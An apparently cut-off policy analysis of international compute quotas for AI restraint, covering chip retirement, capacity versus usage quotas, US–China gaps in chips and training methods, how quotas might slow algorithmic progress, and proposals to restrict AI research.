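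Even if AI chips lasted only four years, retiring old ones would reduce total compute slowly at first, because most AI chips are new. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5x a year. If sales had grown at that rate for the past four years and every party stopped buying chips tomorrow, retirement would remove only about 4% of the world's AI compute by the end of the first year, 14% by the end of the second and 38% by the end of the third. To offset training efficiency that improves 3x a year, the parties would have to cut the total by 67%, 89% and 96% by the same dates. So any capacity quota that kept up with better training methods would force parties to give up chips that still worked.

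### A quota that falls by two thirds

Suppose a state builds the full one gigawatt of AI servers that its capacity quota allows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes to computer hardware and $14 billion to buildings, cooling, power equipment and land. A year after the site opens, training efficiency has tripled, so the parties cut every quota by two thirds.

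The state can still train the same models as on opening day, because a third of its chips now do the work of all of them. But two thirds of the site is above the quota. If hardware loses its value evenly over four years and everything else over twenty, that part is still worth about $24 billion, of which $15 billion is hardware. (Twenty years is the longest term of the data center leases that Nvidia (2026) lists in its filing for the quarter to July.)

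The state loses least if it can move the surplus chips to permitted uses. A quota that covered only training would let it use them to run existing models, which is in high demand. In August, Nvidia could supply only about 70% of what its customers wanted (Chen 2026, *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*). Barnett favors allowing this work because it reduces the economic and political burden of restraint, but warns that the tools for telling training from running models have to advance beyond prototypes. Parties could also use the extra chips to let models reason for longer, which would make up for some of the lost training compute. If the quota covered all AI compute, the state would have to use the chips for other work, such as climate simulation, which would probably earn less.

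A state can sell its surplus to another party only if that party has room under its own quota, and the cut has reduced every party's quota. Suppose four other parties have the same quota and have each built only a quarter of a gigawatt. After the cut, each may have a third of a gigawatt, so together they can take a third of a gigawatt, half of what the state needs to sell. If they had all built up to their quotas, none could lawfully buy the surplus. Selling to a country outside the agreement would recover the money, but inspectors could no longer check the chips.

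Computing capacity can change hands without the chips moving. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. When OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took an adjacent 900-megawatt site. The parties to a quota would have to decide whether shared capacity counted toward its owner's limit or its user's. Otherwise a state could claim to rent out its surplus and keep using it.

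The other parties could compensate the state, which would give it less reason to block the cut. But they would face cuts too, and each would have a claim on the same fund. Guaranteed compensation would also encourage parties to build up to their quotas even when they expected a cut. Paying only for cuts larger than those the parties had announced in advance would weaken that incentive.

Leaving the chips idle is the worst outcome for the state. The surplus hardware would lose about $5 billion in value each year, so waiting would make sense only if the quota were likely to rise again soon. Barnett treats switching chips off, under inspection by rival states, as a last resort because it gives up the economic benefits of running existing models. Idle chips would also worry the other parties, since a state that left the agreement could switch them back on and triple its compute.

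### Cutting use instead of capacity

Under a usage quota, the state could comply with the same cut without selling or dismantling anything, by running its site at a third of its previous level. Operators can do this within days by scheduling fewer jobs or switching servers off, and those with interruptible power connections must already be ready to reduce their power use.

Usage cuts are also easier to reverse than capacity cuts. The parties can't know exactly how fast training efficiency is improving, so they will sometimes cut too much. They could correct a usage quota at the next review, and the chips would be running again within days. If a capacity quota had forced a state to sell its chips, replacing them with B300s would take six to nine months at current waiting times.

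A usage quota gives the state time to look for a buyer or another use, but the state would still lose money. A site limited to a third of its former work earns much less, and its hardware loses value at the same rate whether it is busy or not.

It also leaves a growing gap between a party's quota and its computing capacity. If quotas were cut sixfold each year, a site that had once matched its quota could perform 36 times its allowance after two cuts, and a party that decided to cheat could use up a year's allowance in about ten days. The parties would depend more on measuring operations as cheating became quicker. Inspectors can count chips, but reliable meters for the operations those chips perform are years away.

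The parties could therefore use both kinds of quota. A capacity quota would change slowly, with construction and retirement, and would limit how much computing a party could do if it broke the rules. A usage quota would change at each review to keep up with training methods. A new data center would need to fit only under the capacity quota when construction started, but its owner would still have to guess how much of that capacity the usage quota would let it use.

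### Do investors already bear such risks?

Investors in AI hardware already face large, sudden changes. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that analysts at the research firm Sightline Climate expect delays at 30% to 50% of the data center projects due in 2026, and that Microsoft canceled leases in 2025. Governments cause losses too. When the United States required licenses for H20 chip exports, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations, according to the company filing cited in *Wiki/Primary documents*.

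These shocks have not stopped companies from making long commitments. Nvidia's promises to buy supplies and reserve factory capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, and almost all of it is due by early 2029. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before it places firm orders, though it may have to pay extra. Companies could write similar terms into contracts to allow for quota changes.

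But the comparison understates the losses a quota could cause. Nvidia's H20 charge was about 5% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026, whereas the state in the example loses the use of more than half of its investment within a year. Construction had also not started on many of the delayed data centers. Sims reports that of at least 16 gigawatts due to open in 2026, only about 5 were under construction. A company that delays an unbuilt project loses far less than one that has to shut down a finished site. When one company cancels a lease, another can take it, but a cut in every quota removes many of the possible buyers at once.

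Chip factories are less exposed to quota cuts than data centers are, because they can make chips for other uses. TSMC's new 3-nanometer factories will supply makers of phones and cars as well as AI chips. But Wei told investors that he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 without being sure of demand (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*). Repeated quota cuts would probably lead TSMC to build less, which the parties might welcome.

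Investors can plan for cuts they expect by building less or demanding faster repayment. Unexpected cuts cause most of the damage, which is an argument for notice periods and for setting allocations several years ahead. Unlike a company that loses money on a bad forecast, a state facing a loss of $24 billion could refuse to approve the cut or leave the agreement. Barnett lists investment in data centers, made on the assumption that AI will keep improving, among the things that could make restraint politically difficult.

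### What reviewers can see in advance

Long construction times also give reviewers warning. By September 2026 Epoch AI's public tracker covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Its researchers look for land clearing, roofs and cooling equipment in satellite images, and check what they see against permits and company statements. Epoch AI assumes that a site starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, so an observer who first notices a site at that stage would usually have about five months' notice.

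Reviewers get much more warning about the largest sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecast that no site would have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and named two sites likely to overtake it around the end of that year. Reviewers could look even further ahead by watching suppliers. Nvidia has signed deals to triple or quadruple some of its packaging capacity by the end of 2028, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* cites a forecast that its output of data center chips will grow from 8.2 million in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028.

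Reviewers would not see all new compute. More than half of the world's AI compute was outside Epoch AI's tracker in September, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public lists of data centers vary in completeness. Satellite images would not necessarily show new chips installed in an old building. Some projects also move faster than reviewers could. SpaceXAI built the first Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, about as long as the four-month notice period that Finke recommends for withdrawing from an agreement. Construction also gives warning only of new hardware, not of the better training methods that cause most of the drift.

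Reviewers still have a useful deadline because builders commit most of the money late. Computer hardware makes up about two thirds of a data center's cost, and owners currently have to order it three to nine months ahead to have it ready on opening day. If the parties announced a cut before those orders became firm, the owner could leave part of the building empty and avoid most of the loss. In the example, timely notice would have left the state with about $9 billion in unused buildings and equipment instead of $24 billion in stranded assets.

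## Is the same quota worth the same in every country?

A unit of quota is worth more to a party with better chips or better training methods. Chinese companies rely partly on slower domestic chips because the United States restricts exports of the best ones. American companies keep many of their training methods secret. With identical quotas, the two countries could train very different models. Training methods also spread, so the relative worth of the two quotas can change between reviews even if the quotas stay the same.

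### Chinese and American chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells its main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, in two versions. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory, while the 950DT, due in the last quarter of the year, has faster memory for writing out a model's answers. Both are rated at 2 quadrillion (2 x 10^15) 4-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. The first product may be slower, as TrendForce reports that Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR, reaches 1.56 quadrillion.

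The table shows how much more a party with B300s would get from the same quota than a party with 950DTs. The power row instead compares two systems from 2025.

| Quota counts | Speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6.75x | 2x |
| Money | 3.4x | About equal |
| Electrical power | 2.3x | 1.8x |
| FLOP/s (4-bit) | Equal | 0.3x |

The money row assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which has no authoritative price yet, and $40,000 for the B300.

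Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 older Ascend chips and performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for an Nvidia rack of 72 chips. It uses 2.3 times as much power per operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. As SemiAnalysis explains, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using about five times as many. Under a chip quota, the CloudMatrix would therefore use up about five times as much quota as Nvidia's rack for 1.7 times the compute.

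Equal chip quotas would also come to allow unequal amounts of computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in speed per chip to reach about 17.5x in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. A party that could buy Rubin chips would gain about 2.6 times as much from one year's improvement in hardware as a party that could buy only Huawei chips.

A quota in FLOP/s equalizes speed but favors Huawei chips on memory bandwidth. For the same 4-bit speed, a party with 950DTs would have 3.4 times the memory bandwidth of a party with B300s, which could be an advantage in running models. But Epoch AI expects half the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 to be 950PRs, which have only about 1.35 times the B300's bandwidth at equal speed.

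### Whether both sides could fill the quota

Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. If the United States and China each had a capacity quota of 10 million H100-equivalents and started from nothing, then at 2026 production rates Nvidia could fill the American quota in about five months, while Huawei would need more than eleven years to fill the Chinese one.

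High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Huawei has been using up foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and smugglers have supplied more. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei could make around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even in an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI expects 12 to 18 million.

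An equal quota on capacity could therefore limit American companies years before it limited Chinese ones, unless China could import chips. Until the quota limited Chinese companies, China would lose nothing by agreeing to it.

### Networking, software and reliability

Equal FLOP/s would not guarantee equal results, because the chips that train a frontier model sit idle while they wait for data from one another. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others at the same time, but only about 0.1 outside the rack. Huawei plans a system of 8,192 chips, each able to send 1 terabyte per second into a shared network. Data moving between distant chips may pass through several congested links, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this would slow the data down. The larger system could still suit models that split their work among many specialized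 parts and exchange very short messages.

Software may matter more than the network. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It could improve quickly, because Chinese laboratories are short of compute and so have a strong reason to help Huawei fix it.

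A quota in FLOP/s doesn't adjust for idle chips. Under a quota in total FLOP, idle time slows a party down but uses none of its quota. A training run that crashes still uses up quota, though, and systems with thousands of optical connections have more parts that can fail.

Until chips have reliable meters, the software gap could still affect quotas if inspectors assumed the same rate of use for every chip. If they assumed half of peak speed and Ascend chips reached only 30%, they would count two thirds more operations against China's quota than its chips performed.

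### How far apart are the models?

The best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones, but researchers disagree about how many. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show a similar pattern, partly because many of them are Chinese. In August, four of the five best came from China, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. Later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tests and about seven months on a visual reasoning test.

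Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models depend heavily on the tests used. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the lag was about two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public, so developers could not have trained for them. However, CAISI is an agency of one of the two rivals. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index says the gap "has effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, but a lead in score doesn't translate directly into months.

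The size of a lag also depends on how it is defined. Companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, above the eight-month-old GPT-5 but below Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines. Epoch AI's four-month figure for open models corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points. On a smooth trend, with the frontier rising 14 points a year, the same gap would be almost seven months.

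The next table converts the lags into gaps in training efficiency, assuming that efficiency improves 6x a year and that methods alone explain the lag.

| Lag | Where it comes from | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro | 1.3x |
| 4 months | Open-weight models, early 2026; shortest Chinese lag | 1.8x |
| 7 months | Average Chinese lag since 2023 | 2.8x |
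| 8 months | CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro | 3.3x |
| 14 months | Longest Chinese lag since 2023 | 8.1x |

### Who has the better methods?

Methods probably don't explain the whole lag, because American companies also use more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

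Chinese models look at least as capable as American ones per operation used in training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 x 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scores 150 and took an estimated 6.6 x 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times as much. If efficiency improves 6x a year, six months of progress would account for only about a 2.4x difference.

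Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, two open models released within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, took almost the same compute, but the Chinese model scored 146 and the American one 141.

Neither comparison proves that Chinese methods are better. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative, the error ranges for the two open models overlap, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model it gave away. Chinese developers may also have saved compute through distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale "distillation attacks" on American models. If so, American companies paid for some of the training that made the Chinese models look efficient.

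Nobody outside the American companies knows how much their unpublished methods add. Anthropic argues that the advantage will grow, because researchers with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements. SemiAnalysis instead sees a cycle in which a frontier laboratory finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up.

The record since 2023 fits the cycle better, though the advantage could still grow later. Scharre (2024) predicted in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that developers without access to better chips would be two to three years behind the frontier if methods stayed public, and that capabilities would spread more slowly if companies kept their methods secret. American companies have kept many of their methods secret, yet China's lag has averaged seven months. But Scharre assumed that export controls would work perfectly,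 and they haven't.

Countries without a frontier laboratory can start from an open-weight model and use their quotas to improve it. Their quotas become more valuable whenever a company in another country releases a better open-weight model.

### Two states with equal quotas

Suppose states A and B each have a quota of 10^25 FLOP a year, and A's training methods are three times as efficient. If efficiency improves 6x a year, A is a little over seven months ahead. B would need 3 x 10^25 FLOP to match what A can do with its quota, so A has half of the two states' combined FLOP but three quarters of their effective compute.

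Over the next year, A's methods improve sixfold. B catches up completely by reading what A's researchers publish, copying their unpublished methods and distilling A's models, so B's efficiency improves 18-fold. In the table, one unit of effective compute is 10^25 FLOP used with B's original methods.

| Months | A's quota is worth | B's quota is worth | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
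| 3 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 30% |
| 6 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 37% |
| 9 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 43% |
| 12 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 50% |

At the end of the year, the parties see sixfold progress at the frontier and cut both quotas by a factor of six. A's quota is worth 3 again, as the agreement intended, but B's is also worth 3, up from 1. Total effective compute has risen from 4 to 6. To bring it back to 4, the parties would have to cut the quotas by a factor of nine instead of six, which would leave A with a third less effective compute than it started with and B with twice as much.

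If the parties only want to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, a sixfold cut is enough, because neither state can then do more than A could at the start. But if A agreed to the quota on the understanding that it would stay ahead, no uniform cut can satisfy A.

B might not catch up completely, because a state that only copies stays some distance behind. The relative worth of the quotas changes only when that lag changes, and the Chinese lag has varied between four and 14 months. If methods explained the whole lag, A's advantage would have varied between 1.8x and 8.1x over about three years.

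### Ways to even out the quotas

The parties could give each country a conversion factor. If each of A's operations counted as three, A could perform only 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP a year and would start with the same effective compute as B. But if B caught up within the year and the factor stayed the same, B would end up with three times as much effective compute as A. The factor would also reward inefficiency, because A's allowance would shrink each time its companies found a better method. The companies would therefore have a reason to conceal their improvements. Inspectors would need to know the companies' most valuable secrets to set the factor, since public data don't even show which country has the better methods.

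A conversion factor for chips is easier to defend. Inspectors could run the same programs on an Ascend and a B300 and measure how much work each completes, without seeing anyone's training methods. Huawei would still have less reason to improve its software if every improvement raised the factor for its chips.

If the parties pooled their methods, they would no longer need a factor. Once A published everything, B's quota would be worth three times as much, and the parties would have to cut both quotas by a third to keep the total unchanged. But A's methods would also reach states outside the agreement and developers with clusters too small for inspectors to find. A pool open only to the parties would spread the methods less widely, but nobody could verify that a company had contributed everything it knew. Companies would also invest less in methods that their competitors would get for free.

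The parties could instead give the country that is behind a larger share, for example 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP for B and 5 x 10^24 for A. Both would start with the same effective compute, but once B caught up it would have three times as much as A. By then B might have built data centers to use its larger share and would resist giving it back. Having the extra share expire at the next review would limit this problem, but B might then build less because it would know the share was temporary.

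Conversion factors and larger shares would also change how large a gap each side wants to show. DeepSeek currently gains by claiming to be only two months behind, and American officials have little reason to play down their country's lead. If a longer lag brought a larger quota, Chinese companies could hold back their best models to look further behind, and American officials would cite the Stanford report to argue that the gap is small.

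### What each side would probably ask for

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a compute quota, so their positions have to be inferred. The United States would probably want quotas proportional to the compute each country already has. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Equal quotas would give up that advantage. American negotiators would also have reason to prefer a quota measured in chips or power, refuse to disclose training methods, and ask for a ban on distillation.

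Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to gain a lead of 12 to 24 months, and says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed from that position. If training methods improve 6-fold a year, a lead of that size in methods alone would give the leading countries 6 to 36 times as much effective compute. Equal quotas would not preserve this lead if Chinese companies kept catching up in about seven months. Anthropic competes with those companies, but President Trump has similarly argued that America must stay ahead.

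China would probably ask for equal quotas in FLOP and for the right to buy foreign chips to fill its share. It might also support publishing methods. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes a speech in which Xi Jinping strongly endorsed open source. But a company can release a model's parameters without explaining how it trained them, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private.

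China might accept limits on training more easily than limits on running models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap, capable models through the economy, with a government target of 70% adoption of AI applications, agents and devices by 2027. China also controls much of the world's supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, so it could respond to tighter American controls with its own restrictions. Any deal on equal quotas would probably have to include American chip sales to China, which the two governments still dispute.

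## Would a quota slow the progress that erodes it?

Estimates of how fast training methods improve come from years when AI companies were also multiplying their compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that such estimates may credit better software with gains that only more compute made possible. A quota would hold compute back, so training methods might improve more slowly and the parties might need fewer reviews. Progress may slow both because some methods pay off only in large training runs and because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to new methods.

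### Methods that need large training runs

Most of the evidence on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. In their small experiments, all the improvements they tested together cut the compute needed by less than 10x. Allowing for methods they could not test, they estimate that the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 was under 100x for small training runs. That is at most about 1.5x a year, half the historical estimate of 3x.

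Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain from better training methods at 2023 scale, measured in logarithms. They are the switch to Transformers and the adoption of Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Both save more as training runs grow, and the compute behind notable models was growing about 4.1x a year. A fixed quota rules out that growth, so better methods would erode it only as fast as people found ones that help at its scale.

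Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow progress. They also expect limits to keep laboratories from noticing some discoveries. Chinchilla scaling barely differs from the older rule in small runs, so a laboratory restricted to small runs might have tried it and seen no reason to switch. But the team ran no experiments on better data, and better tuning of the older designs could shrink the advantage they measured.

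### How much compute the discoveries took

A year before *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 improvements to pre-training. Developers had used all of them in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose makers described their training in detail. For each improvement, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the FLOP of its experiments and noted the hardware. A few examples show the range:

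| Improvement | Year | FLOP in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits words into pieces) | 2015 | 9 x 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 x 10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's training across many chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P (combines several ways of splitting up training) | 2021 | Negligible | About 480 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to do the same calculation) | 2022 | 6 x 10^20 | 2.5 |
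| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several words at once) | 2024 | 3.9 x 10^23 | Not reported |

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model, although some needed hundreds of chips for a short time. Among the rest, the FLOP used grew 2.5x a year (95% confidence interval 1.9x to 3.4x). The capacity of the hardware used grew 2.1x a year, faster than the price of computing fell, so researchers were spending more.

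Barnett then asked which improvements researchers could still have made under a cap on usage or on capacity. Capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

The quotas discussed so far are much larger than that. According to Barnett's figures, the published experiments behind all 36 improvements used about 1.5 x 10^24 FLOP in total. A party with a quota of 10^25 FLOP a year could have repeated that decade of experiments with 15% of one year's quota.

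However, that sum leaves out failed experiments, which researchers tend not to publish, and the earlier work each paper built on. Barnett has no figures for either. Many papers tested an idea only at a small scale, and other teams later used far more compute to find out whether it worked in large models. A quota mostly affects this later testing. The study also leaves out post-training and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

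Some of the errors instead overstate the slowdown, because researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett suspects that strict caps would also steer them toward methods that need less compute, the kind that erode a quota fastest.

The compute needed for new methods is also rising. If the trends continue to 2028, the median improvement will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, and they would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

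### Can researchers replace experiments?

How much a quota slows progress depends on whether a laboratory short of compute can make up for the shortage with more or better researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, extra researchers can largely replace the missing compute, but if it is below one, the scarcer input limits progress.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the extreme case, in which only compute matters:

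dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) E^λ

One model of AI progress links training efficiency to the compute spent on experiments. It accounts for how much additional experiments speed up progress and how much harder new ideas become to find. While experiment compute grows at a steady rate, training efficiency grows at a rate proportional to that one. The model forecasts the longest tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of task length halves too. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029.

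The equation also shows what would happen if a quota froze E. If compute had been growing by a factor of e^r a year, then t years after the freeze efficiency would have grown by:

(1 + λrt)^(1/β)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has improved about 3.5x a year. If compute for experiments has grown 4.1x a year, like training compute, then r is 1.41 and λ/β is about 0.89. Nobody knows λ itself, so the table uses two values.

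| Years after the freeze | No freeze | Freeze, λ = 1 | Freeze, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5x | 2.2x | 2.6x |
| 3 | 43x | 4.3x | 7.5x |
| 5 | 525x | 6.4x | 15x |

By the fifth year the quota would loosen by only 20% to 35% a year, and the parties could review it much less often. The quota's unit would matter more than it seemed to earlier. Under a quota counted in chips, E would keep growing about 1.6x a year as the chips improved, and growth in training efficiency would settle at about 1.5x a year instead of fading. A quota that covered only large training runs would not limit the growth of experiments.

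The model assumes that researchers' labor never limits progress, an assumption Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. When they add labor as a second input in an appendix, progress continues under a freeze for as long as the number of researchers grows.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As salaries rose relative to the price of computing, the companies used much more compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. That suggests researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

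A second estimate used the number of experiments near the size of a company's largest models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, and the estimate fell to -0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that compute and researchers cannot replace each other.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, in every year. When they changed how they priced compute, the first estimate fell below one, from 2.58 to 0.89.

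Under the second version, a party's methods would improve as fast with a quota as without one, even though experiments are indispensable. Experiments are counted relative to the size of the largest model, and a quota would stop that model from growing. A party could therefore divide its quota between research and training in the same proportions as before and run as many near-frontier experiments each year. The quota would slow progress only if raw compute matters and researchers cannot fully replace it.

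*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for AI systems that help with research. For progress to speed up with no growth in staff or compute, which is close to the situation under a fixed quota, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so progress under a frozen quota would probably slow. But they report that the figure has been rising lately, and they don't rule out that progress could soon speed up by itself. They also list what outsiders most need to know, including how fast methods improve inside the laboratories and how each laboratory splits its research spending among people, data and compute. Inspectors metering a usage quota would already collect some of this information.

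AI research could also progress with less experimental compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists better extrapolation from small tests, experiments that use less compute, and improvements that need no experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* omits experimental compute from its model and leaves a full accounting to future work.

A quota on all compute would therefore probably slow the progress that erodes it, but nobody can say by how much. Negotiators shouldn't assume a slowdown when they set the first cuts. If progress does slow, reviewers will see it in their measurements and can space out later reviews.

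### Restricting the research instead

The parties could also try to stop training methods from improving, so that a given amount of compute keeps producing about the same capability and the quota rarely needs changing. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty takes this approach. It restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into training across scattered sites. It also restricts research into better AI chips and ways to make them, which would make a quota that counted chips more stable too. A division of the treaty's technical body would classify this research as banned or controlled, and inspectors would monitor the controlled research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

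As a further check on large training runs, MIRI suggests a list of approved methods that existed before the agreement. Inspectors monitoring a run would treat any newer method as evidence of banned research. MIRI expects compute to track capability better under such rules. It admits to gambling that nobody could build a superintelligence with the old methods below the compute level it would ban, or with secretly developed methods below the lower level at which monitoring would start.

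Inspectors would also have to verify what researchers are doing. The draft provides for interviews, tracking of former AI researchers' jobs, auditors inside high-risk organizations, and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

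The precedents come mostly from weapons research. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private industry. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the case that might have decided it. In the 1990s an international center gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

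The first serious objection is that most improvements to general models also help with permitted applications, so officials would have to decide case by case what counts as general. Scher and colleagues hope for narrow rules but concede that the rules may have to be fairly broad within AI. They also leave room for the rules to cover other approaches to AI, including ones that imitate the brain.

Enforcement may be harder still. In Barnett's catalog, 24 of the 36 improvements took less than 10^22 FLOP. The draft's largest unmonitored cluster could perform that much computation in about a week, though several of the 24 needed many more chips for a short time. Inspectors who watch chips would miss much of this work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different approach to AI. Barnett adds in *The Closing Window* that researchers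 could move to countries that refuse inspection, and that governments may not open classified programs to foreign inspectors. If AI systems could do the research themselves, rules aimed at people would achieve much less.

A ban would also give up benefits, because better methods make harmless models cheaper too, and more efficient chips use less electricity whatever they run. Critics worry that monitoring researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That answer will persuade governments that expect superintelligence soon, but not those that want a quota only to slow AI down.

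### When a lower quota no longer helps

Without restrictions on research, the parties can keep lowering a quota only while they can detect the compute it forbids. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that continued progress would eventually let people train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor, and perhaps later on a single consumer graphics chip. At that point compute limits would probably be unworkable. Barnett expects that governments will need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

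The draft by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. At half speed, those chips could perform about 5 x 10^23 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP with today's methods (nobody knows the real number), the time until 16 H100s could train it within a year is:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Model needs 10^26 FLOP today | Model needs 10^27 FLOP today |
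|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 13 years | 19 years |
| 3x | 4.8 years | 6.9 years |
| 6x | 3.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 10x | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |

The 1.5x row is roughly the pace Gundlach and colleagues found for small training runs. If that pace holds for small clusters, the parties have more than a decade. If the faster estimates hold there too, they have two to seven years, however often they meet.

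Training across several small sites would bring the date forward, because each site could stay within the exemption. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for the data traffic from such training, though a skilled adversary might disguise this traffic. The parties could also shrink the exemption, but inspectors would then have to look for computers that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

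## How short must reviews become if AI automates algorithmic research?

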